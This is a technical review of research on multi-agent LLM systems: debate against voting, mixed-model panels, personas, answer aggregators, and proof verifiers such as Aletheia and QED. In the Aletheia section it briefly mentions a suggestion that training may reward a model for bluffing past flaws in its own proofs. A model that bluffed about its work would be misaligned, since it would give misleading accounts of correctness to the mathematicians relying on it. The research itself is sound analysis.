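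Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a model can gain new abilities during training even when the total number of problems it can solve falls. In their experiments, the model learned to solve some problems that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, and 256 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem cannot improve coverage, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, but it can narrow the model's approach. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

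d'Aliberti and colleagues tried a different remedy. They stored one example of each correct solution the model found during training and had it practice them all equally often. On the smallest model they tested, with half a billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90% compared with one standard algorithm, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. At least for small models on these problems, training for accuracy does not have to sacrifice variety.

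## Panels mixed from different models, personas and methods

Developers who cannot retrain their models can still diversify a panel by combining different models, giving copies of one model different instructions, or starting a debate from answers that disagree. Several teams have tested whether such panels give better answers, and their conclusions depend heavily on the baseline they compared against.

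### The average member, the best member or a vote

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) recommend mixing models. They changed four debate methods only by choosing at random, for each agent response, whether GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B would write it. They report gains of 2.7% to 8.2% across nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

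Those are relative gains over the average of two uniform panels, one for each model. A more useful comparison for someone building a panel would be with the better of the two, which was always the all-GPT-4o-mini panel.

| Debate method | Average of the uniform panels | Better uniform panel | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds (Du and colleagues' method) | 72.1% | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 70.0% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
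| ChatEval | 72.2% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 72.1% | 75.7% | 74.0% |

Compared with the better panel, three methods gained 0.3 to 2.4 points and AgentVerse lost 1.7. GPT-4o-mini reasoning alone, step by step, averaged 77.0%, higher than any of the mixed panels. On the seven benchmarks that allowed voting, a vote among samples of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.4% and the best mixed panel scored 80.0%. Mixing did help on some tasks, such as AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, where the best mixed panel beat the GPT-4o-mini vote by three points. But *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for auditing such comparisons, notes that Zhang and colleagues did not match tokens or cost.

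In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared mixed panels with the best panel built from a single model and concluded that mixing models usually doesn't help. Their panels had three agents, drawn from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Tasks and debate method | Worst uniform panel | Mixed panel | Best uniform panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, ordinary debate | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
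| Text, with a devil's advocate | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Text, with assigned reasoning methods | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Images, ordinary debate | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Images, with a devil's advocate | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Images, with assigned reasoning methods | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

The mixed panel beat the best uniform one in only one of the six comparisons, but it was always much closer to the best than to the worst. So the two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. In both, a mixed panel easily beat the average of the uniform panels and was roughly level with the best one. Mixing is therefore useful mainly to someone who doesn't know which model suits the task.

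Neither study compared a mixed debate with a vote among the same models, which would separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of debating. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) includes such a control, in which different models answer once and vote without debating. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran one on a large scale, with 80 teams of three drawn from a pool of 19 open-weight models. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine responses, while the control took three independent answers from each of the same models and held a vote.

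Voting averaged 89.4% and debate averaged 88.4%. The gap was 1.04 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 1.6, and 0.93 points on a second set of questions. Teams of five agents drawn from four models did about equally well whether they voted or debated.

Debate overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities in mixed teams, compared with 42.9% in uniform teams. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. In those cases, however, debate gained 13.5 points on average and voting gained 16.4, so the benefit came from combining different models, and debate added nothing to it.

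### When a weaker model helps a vote

Suppose that models A and B answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, A being right 80% of the time and B 75%. Both are right on 60% of the questions, and they disagree on 35%. If a third model, C, joins the vote, it decides only those disagreements. If C is right on a share $d$ of them, the majority is right with probability

$$0.60+0.35\,d.$$

A alone is right 80% of the time, so the vote beats A only if $d$ is above 0.20/0.35, or 57%.

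| Third model | Its accuracy alone | When A and B disagree | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, with independent errors | 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| Much weaker, with independent errors | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Weaker, and poor at the questions that divide A and B | 70% | 50% | 77.5% |
| A copy of B that always gives B's answer | 75% | 43% | 75.0% |

The copy of B is more accurate than the model in the first row, but it lowers the vote's accuracy to 75% because B and its copy always outvote A. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing a third member. A builder with graded answers can measure $d$ directly. The threshold also depends on the baseline. If a vote among three samples of A would be 82% accurate, C must be right on 63% of the disagreements to be the better addition.

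Weighting the votes can limit the damage from a weak member. With independent errors and two options, the best weight for a model of accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives A 1.39 and B 1.10. B and C can then outvote A only if C's weight exceeds 0.29, equivalent to an accuracy of 57%, so an independent C's vote has no effect exactly when it would do harm. The rule fails with the copy of B, because giving the copy a weight of 1.10 counts B's opinion twice. No weights can help on questions that every member gets wrong.

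With $K$ options the weight becomes $\log\frac{p(K-1)}{1-p}$. When Ferreira and colleagues applied the two-option formula to questions with four or five options, models with accuracy below 50% got negative weights even though they were far better than guessing, and the weighted vote did worse than a plain majority. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy increased the lead over debate from 1.04 to 1.35 points.

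In these teams, the models' ability mattered more than the differences between them. Votes averaged 93.2% for three strong models, 92.2% for two strong models and a weak one, and 76.7% for three weak ones. One strong model with two weak ones averaged 89.3%, slightly more than three middling models at 88.2%. These averages come from teams with different members, so they don't show what happens when a team swaps one model for another.

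### Personas and assigned methods

Ferreira and colleagues also tested personas on 23 models. Each debate was among three copies of the same model. Their 50 personas were deliberately extreme, including a Roman jurist, a Zen master who speaks in riddles and an infant who cannot yet talk.

To measure how much a trio varied, they represented each persona's description as a vector computed from the debating model's activations and calculated the similarity of every pair. Their score is the determinant of the matrix of these similarities. For two personas with similarity $s$, it would be $1-s^2$, which is 0.02 when $s=0.99$ (near-duplicates) and 0.75 when $s=0.5$. For each model, they ran 11 trios, from the most similar to the most distinct.

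| Change in accuracy compared with debate without personas | Most similar trio | Most distinct trio |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| MMLU | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |

Personas lowered accuracy in every case, and the most similar ones lowered it most. Ferreira and colleagues call this a "persona tax" that variety partly offsets. The evidence that variety helps is weaker than the evidence that personas hurt, because more distinct personas did not make the agents' first answers disagree more. The effects of individual personas also differed by as much as 21 points, so the trios of similar personas may have done worse because of which personas they contained.

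None of the personas was chosen to suit the task, so the experiment does not show whether sensible roles help. The penalty was smaller for more capable models. In the largest one, Llama-4-Scout, the most distinct trio beat a vote among nine samples, by 87% to 83% on MMLU and 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. Varying the randomness of sampling between agents, an even simpler way to add variety, changed the accuracy of a vote by less than half a percentage point.

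Assigning reasoning methods seems more promising than assigning characters. Li and colleagues tested a debate method in which one agent reasons step by step, another first considers the general principle, and a third writes a program. On text, this method scored 1.7 to 11.3 points lower than ordinary debate for all five models, despite an extra round. On images, where the agents were assigned different reasoning methods from those used on text, it scored 0.2 to 3.0 points higher.

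Li and colleagues suggest that images contain more for different perspectives to pick up. A simpler possible explanation is that the panel gained mainly from including one method that suited the task. One of the methods assigned for images was to answer immediately, and on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, all five models did better that way than by reasoning step by step. Without PathVQA, the assigned methods beat ordinary debate for only two of the five models.

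### Starting from answers that disagree

Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65% of the failures to agents reinforcing each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17%, a right answer came up but was not selected as the final answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for each problem. They choose starting answers that cover more of the possibilities, and they train agents to state how confident they are.

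The first remedy needs no training. For a debate among five agents, it samples ten answers instead of five, then picks five one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the number of different answers. In the treasure chest problem, ten samples might contain 595 seven times, 560 twice and 225 once. The method takes one of each and fills the other two places from the remainder. The right answer, 595, is then certain to be present, but it could have as few as two of the five places even though 70% of the samples supported it, and the debate has to make up for those lost votes.

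Zhu and colleagues prove that this selection cannot lower the chance of success as long as starting from more distinct answers does not make debates less successful. That condition is close to what they want to show, and their evidence for it is weak. Across 26,624 debates per model, the correlation between the variety of initial answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B.

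Another method trains agents to state their confidence during the debate. Each agent gives a score from 0 to 10 with its answer, which the training converts to a probability $w$. The reward is proportional to $\log w$ for a right answer and $\log(1-w)$ for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of −0.61 if it states 0.7, but −0.76 if it states 0.9, so it does best by reporting its confidence accurately. A second part of the reward, for giving the right answer after reading the others, trains agents to use the scores.

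In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, every answer counts as one unit of evidence, and the expected belief in the right answer never changes. Zhu and colleagues prove that it rises if each answer counts in proportion to its confidence and right answers tend to come with more confidence. Take the agent with 6 units for the right answer and 4 against, and suppose that a right answer counts as 0.8 units and a wrong one as 0.4. After it reads one answer from a copy, its expected belief is

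$$0.6\times\frac{6.8}{10.8}+0.4\times\frac{6}{10.4}=0.609,$$

up from 0.6. Models do not meet the condition automatically, since the confidence scores that Li, Krishnan and Padman calculated were almost unrelated to correctness.

| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote of five | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
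| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Varied starting answers greatly improved debate, but it beat a vote by only about a point, and on MMLU as a whole it scored about two points lower than the vote. The comparison also favors debate, because the vote used five responses, while a five-round debate that starts from ten candidates uses 30. A vote among 30 samples, or even ten, would have been a fairer test.

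Trained confidence helped more. Part of its gain may come from the additional training, since Zhu and colleagues trained the models on four of the six benchmarks. They trained another version to choose the best answer without rewarding confidence. Starting from varied answers, this version averaged 74.0% for Qwen, two points below the version with confidence, and 70.0% for Llama, one point below.

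### Debate makes creative work more alike

Agreeing on the right answer does no harm when a question has only one, but someone who asks five times for a story or a research idea wants five different ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both quality and variety in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*. Five agents wrote, read each other's work and revised it twice, and a judge running the same model chose the best result. The variety score is an effective number of distinct results among five runs, from 1 if they are identical to 5 if they have nothing in common.

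When copies of Qwen3-8B proposed scientific ideas, picking the best of five independent proposals gave a quality score of 67.2 out of 100 and a variety score of 2.58. Debate raised quality to 74.0 but lowered variety to 2.47. Increasing the number of debate rounds from one to five raised quality from 69.9 to 78.0 and lowered variety from 2.54 to 2.38.

Panels of five models from different families lost variety in the same way.

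| Five model families | Ideas: quality | Ideas: variety | Practical problems: quality | Practical problems: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals, best one chosen | 79.2 | 3.41 | 78.8 | 2.89 |
| Debate | 85.6 | 3.29 | 84.1 | 2.63 |
| Debate with the two changes below | 84.3 | 3.91 | 84.2 | 3.08 |

The quality comparison did not match compute, since each debate took 16 model calls and each independent selection took six. The measurements show that separate debates were more alike. Nguyen and colleagues argue that convergence within a debate necessarily has this effect, but each debate could converge on a different idea.

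Two changes more than restored the variety. Each agent kept one way of thinking throughout the debate, such as analytical, emotional or practical, and read only the two proposals least like its own. Together they raised variety to 3.04 in the test with Qwen3-8B and scientific ideas. When agents read the two most similar proposals instead, variety was still 2.75, so about half of the gain did not depend on choosing distant peers. Personas based on occupations, such as economist or lawyer, brought variety back only to 2.58.

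These instructions reduced quality only slightly, unlike the personas that Ferreira and colleagues tested on questions with right answers. Another model scored the quality, but people broadly agreed with its scores. In a small test on 40 prompts, people found the new method's results more varied for 35 of them. On quality, they preferred the new method for nine prompts and ordinary debate for ten, and rated the other 21 as ties.

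### Mixed panels of reasoning models

Zhang, Li and Zhu and their colleagues ran debates with models that do not write long reasoning traces. Ferreira and colleagues included reasoning models in their pool for mixed teams, among them versions of Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, but did not report results for reasoning-model teams separately. By their published scores, these three families supplied five of the eight strong models. Debate reliably beat a vote only in teams of three strong models, by 93.7% to 93.2%. This hints that stronger reasoners get more out of debate, but half a percentage point is a very small gain.

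Two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were used only in the tests with copies of the same model. With the most distinct personas, they lost one point on grade-school mathematics, none on MMLU and 3.5 points on CommonsenseQA, somewhat less than the average model lost.

Long traces can also distort comparisons between debate and voting. When a debate's transcript outgrew the context window, agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the last round's answers were empty on three of the tasks. Uniform debates trailed voting by an average of 1.84 points, but by only 0.06 with larger windows. On GPQA, a low limit on thinking cut off the independent samples, which made debate appear to lead by 3.2 points. With the full thinking budget, debate trailed by 0.6. In a mixed panel, one model with very long traces could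 use up the context window that the other models need.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) tests this more directly, using small models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Teams of three Qwen3-4B agents and two weaker Qwen2.5-3B agents averaged 52.4% accuracy on four benchmarks after debate when all five had ordinary training. When all five had been trained for debate, debating raised the mixed team's accuracy by 5.0 points, the largest gain of any team. But the most accurate team, at 56.9%, had only Qwen3-4B agents, three trained for debate and two not.

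Nilayam and colleagues got larger gains by adding an honest reasoning model to their panels, but that model was much stronger than some of the models it joined. A trial that combined different reasoning models of equal ability, and compared their debate with a vote among the same models, would show how much the differences between models contribute on their own.

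## Reasoning models as judges of answers and critics of proofs

A vote can discard a right answer that only a few agents gave, and in a debate the other agents can talk those few out of it. A third option is to have the agents work separately and then have another agent read their finished work. The extra reasoning then goes into comparing and checking that work.

### Training a model to combine answers

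Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model called AggLM for this job, starting from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model.

1. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions, in thinking mode, to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The researchers divided these into 16 sets of eight. They called a set easy if its most common answer was right, and hard if it was wrong.
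3. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones.
4. AggLM read a problem with one set of solutions. The instructions warned that any, all or none of them might be right, and told it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. It then wrote its own reasoning trace and solution.
5. AggLM then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

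The third step is there because easy and hard sets each cause problems on their own. Without filtering, easy sets outnumbered hard ones 2.7 to 1, so a model that always copied the most common answer would have been right 73% of the time without checking anything. With hard sets alone, the model often fails at every attempt, so all its attempts earn the same reward and it learns nothing from comparing them. It may also learn to avoid the most common answer, which is wrong in every hard set.

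| Easy sets per 100 hard ones | AggLM's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (no filtering) | 43.0% |
| No training | 41.5% |

The exact balance hardly mattered, since even five easy sets per hundred hard ones brought most of the benefit.

These figures are averages over four school mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The next table uses the same competitions and varies the model that wrote the eight solutions.

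| Author of the eight solutions | One solution | Majority vote | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 33.0% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 57.8% | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | 7.9% | 12.4% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.9% |

In the first row, AggLM beat the vote by 4.1 points, which closed a third of the gap between the vote and oracle accuracy. It gained most when the eight solutions disagreed and did about as well as the vote when most of them agreed. It also beat the vote when the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model than AggLM itself.

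Neither extra computation nor extra practice in mathematics explains AggLM's gain. An aggregation took about 3,400 tokens and a solution about 10,800, so aggregating eight solutions added only 4% to the tokens used to generate them. On three of the four competitions, AggLM did better with eight solutions than a vote did with sixteen. Training Qwen3-1.7B to solve the same problems directly raised its accuracy on a single attempt by only 1.5 points.

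In the last row, AggLM came close to oracle accuracy, but Qwen3-1.7B, the model it was built from, scores 33.0% when it thinks about the problems alone. Reading eight hasty solutions left AggLM 13 points below that, perhaps because it reasoned more briefly or because the bad solutions misled it, as peers can mislead a debater. A published trace shows the risk of being misled. All eight solutions to a geometry problem were wrong, and AggLM correctly worked out 510. It then considered another solution's answer of 508 and wrote "I'm not sure" before keeping 510.

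### A lone right answer

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) used judges without any special training. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after an unstated transformation, and the solver gets two guesses at applying the same transformation to a new grid.

Land collected up to 29 attempts at each grid from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the models worked from text, in some they worked from images, and in some they wrote a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each gave two points to its first choice and one point to its second. The two grids with the most points became the guesses.

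On one puzzle, 12 attempts produced the same wrong grid, 8 agreed on a different wrong grid, and only one was right. A vote would have used both guesses on the wrong grids, but the judges included the right one. Nearly all the attempts had found the main rule, which was to stamp a pattern at marked places, and the judges identified that they differed over stamps that ran off the edge of the grid. The judges could not determine from the examples whether to leave such stamps out or cut them off at the edge, so they used one guess for each reading.

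This was an unusually good case. The public test had 167 grids from 120 puzzles. Submitting the two most common answers for each grid would have solved 120 grids, and the judges' choices solved seven more. At least one attempt was right on 144 grids, so the judges recovered 7 of the 24 where the vote missed a correct attempt, a share close to AggLM's. A judge also solved one more grid by combining parts of several wrong attempts.

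The judges passed over a correct attempt on the other 17 puzzles. In one of these, the examples showed water flowing downward, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges dismissed as outliers the few that accounted for them. More thorough reasoning may not help much with such puzzles, because the examples are consistent with more than one rule.

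Judging was good value, at 13% of the run's $2,390 cost. But these figures come from a single run on puzzles that Land had also used to tune the system. Land did not test whether the judges would have chosen as well from the grids alone, without reading the reasoning.

A judge does not always benefit from more candidates. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) describes a system in which a final agent compares the reasoning of four agents that work in different ways. Removing the agents that suited a task poorly cut token use by up to 85% and raised accuracy.

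### Aletheia's loop

Voting doesn't help with proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common. One false step can also invalidate a long proof that is otherwise sound, so someone has to read each proof.

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia does some of this reading itself. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe three parts, all built on the same Gemini model. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, and a verifier looks for flaws in it. According to Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, the verifier has three options:

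- if the solution is correct, it becomes the final output;
- if it needs minor fixes, a reviser makes them and sends it back to the verifier;
- if it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again.

Aletheia stops when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. If the attempts run out, it can report that it found no solution.

The team separated the verifier from the generator after noticing that the model could find flaws in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws because training rewards it for bluffing, or because a long reasoning trace lends misleading support to its conclusion. The second explanation would fit the suggestion that a fresh copy of a model helps most when the first has settled early on a wrong approach.

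On a set of 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. It returned solutions to 29 and scored 96% on those. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of its answers were right. On both sets, it outscored Gemini Deep Think, its underlying reasoning system, at every level of computation tested. A mathematician with limited time to check proofs may care more about the share of answers that are right than the number of problems answered.

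A second comparison favors Aletheia less clearly. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think 13 research problems that Aletheia had solved, and Deep Think solved eight of them using twice the computation. Selecting the problems this way helped Aletheia, which might have missed some on a second run, and excluded any problem that only Deep Think could solve.

### What the experts rejected

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the database then listed as open, and they report what happened to the answers in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

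| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that experts could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically right | 63 |
| Right, and about the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The verifier had approved every answer, but experts rejected 68.5% of those they could mark. Another 50 were valid but pointless, because Aletheia had read the question in a way that often made it trivial. Of the remaining 13, five cited published solutions and four turned out to match earlier ones. The last four seemed new, though two were only partial results, and the experts thought none was substantial enough for a research paper.

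Human graders can also disagree about a proof. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, which relied at one point on "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted the step, the fifth thought it lacked rigor, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

Newer versions of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions in February 2026. Both answered the same six problems and returned nothing on the other four. Most of the experts consulted accepted four of one version's answers and five of the other's, for a total of nine out of twelve. The headline result of six problems solved counts only the better answer to each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise. For one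 of those six answers, two of the seven experts did not accept it.

With some human guidance, OpenAI's internal model solved two of the four problems left unanswered. An agent that can admit failure avoids wasting experts' time, but it may give up on work that another system could finish, or its verifier may reject that work.

### The arithmetic of a verifier

The share of accepted proofs that are right depends on the verifier and also on the proofs it receives. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $s$ the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of its acceptances that are right, called its precision, is

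$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct, a verifier that accepts 80% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones will accept 80 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so 64% of the proofs it accepts will be correct. If it accepted only 1% of wrong proofs, it would accept 9 of them, and the share of accepted proofs that are correct would rise to about 90%.

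| Share of candidates that are correct | Precision if it accepts 5% of wrong ones | Precision if it accepts 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

When correct proofs are rare, reducing $f$ improves precision far more than raising $s$ does. A verifier that accepted every correct proof in the example, but also 5% of the wrong ones, would have a precision of only 69%.

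The same verifier also looks much worse on harder problems. This may partly explain why experts accepted about a third of Aletheia's Erdős answers as technically right but three quarters of its FirstProof answers. Every FirstProof problem had a known solution, while many of the Erdős problems may have been out of reach. The FirstProof runs also used better models, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the verifier itself improved.

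A loop makes false acceptances more likely, because each new attempt gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a problem is so hard that all the generator's attempts are wrong, and the verifier has an independent 5% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it has accepted a wrong proof is 23% after five attempts ($1-0.95^5$) and 40% after ten.

Aletheia's record on the Erdős problems is in this range. At most 637 of the 700 problems lacked a technically correct answer, and Aletheia returned a flawed answer on at least 137 of these, or 22%. That is a poor result for the loop as a whole, but a verifier that accepts one flawed attempt in twenty could produce it with five attempts per problem. A stricter limit on attempts would reduce the number of false proofs, but it would also lose some correct ones that would have come later.

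### Seventeen accepted proofs

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system with a much stricter verifier, which receives only the problem and the proof, not the prover's reasoning. The verifier first compares the claim the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, to catch proofs that add an assumption or settle only a special case. It then checks that the proof is complete, that every cited theorem exists and is stated correctly, and that the parts of the argument fit together. It checks the proof line by line only if it passes all these tests.

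The prover must also mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full. An and colleagues had found that models tended to prove the easy parts at length and dismiss the hard ones with "clearly". For difficult problems, another agent writes a plan first. If the proof fails, a further agent decides whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start over.

Seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 unsolved research projects, and QED solved five of them without human guidance. When GPT-5.5 was the verifier, it accepted 17 of the 214 candidate proofs it examined, and experts then accepted all 17.

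This precision is excellent, but it doesn't measure how many correct proofs QED rejected. Experts did not grade the other 197 candidates. The verifier accepted 85% of the correct proofs if 3 of those were correct, but only 25% if 51 were. Rejecting a correct proof does little harm when the prover can write another, but if the prover solves a problem only once in fifty attempts, nobody may ever see the solution.

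Seventeen proofs is also a small sample. Even if 16% of the verifier's acceptances were wrong in the long run, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 17 right in a row. The uncertainty is probably greater, because QED solved only five projects and several of the 17 proofs may concern the same problem.

An and colleagues call the result a "false-positive rate" of zero. That term usually means the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepts, which is $f$ in the formula above, but they measured the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, or 1 minus the precision. The two can differ greatly, as in the first worked example, where $f$ is 5% but 36% of the accepted proofs are wrong.

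It is hard to say which part of QED explains its success. As a baseline, GPT-5.5 Pro made five single attempts at each of two probability problems that QED had solved, and none of the ten produced a complete proof. But one of QED's solutions had cost about $1,000 and the other $200, so QED had used far more computation. Removing parts of the system on the same two problems was more informative. Without the marked steps, the prover worked out the easier half of a result and only sketched the harder half. Without a separate plan, it kept changing its approach and solved neither problem completely.

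### Checking itself, a relative or another family

Aletheia and QED's GPT-5.5 runs each used one model both to write proofs and to check them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a good idea in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, Sudoku and questions of fact. Each verifier reasoned about a proposed solution before declaring it correct or incorrect.

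The main measure, verifier gain, is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. It estimates the improvement from sampling new solutions until the verifier accepts one. If 10% of candidates are correct and the verifier's precision is 64%, the gain is 54 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of a different family. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

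Part of this pattern comes from how it was measured. A solver that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, whoever checks its work. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is always strong, while the figure for other families averages over many weaker solvers. How often models accept wrong solutions is therefore better evidence. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Even this is not conclusive, since the mistakes that a strong model still makes may be harder for any checker to spot.

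The results from larger systems are mixed. An and colleagues found in early tests that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even in a separate call. GPT-5.5 later checked its own proofs with no known false acceptances, perhaps because it had a detailed checklist. Land found that three judges from different companies did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2, the strongest judge. A model from a different family is therefore a sensible first choice of verifier if it is of similar ability, but a weaker model from another family may do worse than a strong model with a fresh context and precise instructions. No experiment covered here compared these two options on research proofs with everything else equal.

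Luong and Mirrokni recommend a simpler precaution, which is to ask a model to prove or refute a statement in the same request, so that the wording doesn't push it toward either. This takes almost no extra effort and works with any model.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in such detail that an ordinary program can check every step. Unless the checker has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof, so $f$ in the formula is zero and the precision is 100%, however rare correct proofs are. A system can also make any number of attempts without raising the risk of a false acceptance.

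Most of the results above come from systems that write ordinary prose, because only a tiny part of research mathematics exists in Lean. Once someone has found a proof, another model can translate it into Lean. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a plasma physics project in which Gemini Deep Think wrote the proof and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The project used models from different families because they were good at different things, and neither had to be trusted to make the final judgment because Lean checked the proof.

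Formal checking also lets researchers test models on unsolved problems without a team of experts to grade every proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) selected 68 open Erdős problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, and allowed each system $300 per problem. Only the newest model tested solved any, with a success rate of 3%, or roughly $10,000 per solution. This figure is more reliable than Aletheia's 13 of 700, which took experts weeks to establish and fell as they found more of the solutions in print.

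Lean does not check whether a proof answers the right question. Its guarantee holds only if the formal statement of the problem is correct, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains. Aletheia's 50 valid but pointless answers could all have passed a formal check of the wrong statement. For problem 75, even a faithful formal version of the published question would have been wrong, because Erdős misstated the question in the paper that the database cites. Lean users still need a mathematician, or a verifier like QED's, to compare the formal statement with the intended question.

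## Teams and single agents given the same computing budget

Aletheia, QED and similar systems use far more computation on a problem than a model that answers once. A single agent could use that computation to reason for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that one agent with the whole thinking budget usually did at least as well as a team that divided it.

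### One trace or a divided budget

Multi-hop questions require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. Tran and Kiela took such questions from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. For each question they capped the total number of thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. The single agent could spend the whole cap on one trace, while five kinds of team had to share it:

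- sequential, in which a planner breaks the question into steps and workers carry them out in order;
- subtasks, in which workers solve separate parts in parallel;
- roles, with two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic;
- debate, in which two agents answer and then criticize each other;
- ensemble, in which several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

In all but the ensemble, a further agent wrote the final answer. The table averages accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks.

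| Thinking cap | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 tokens | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

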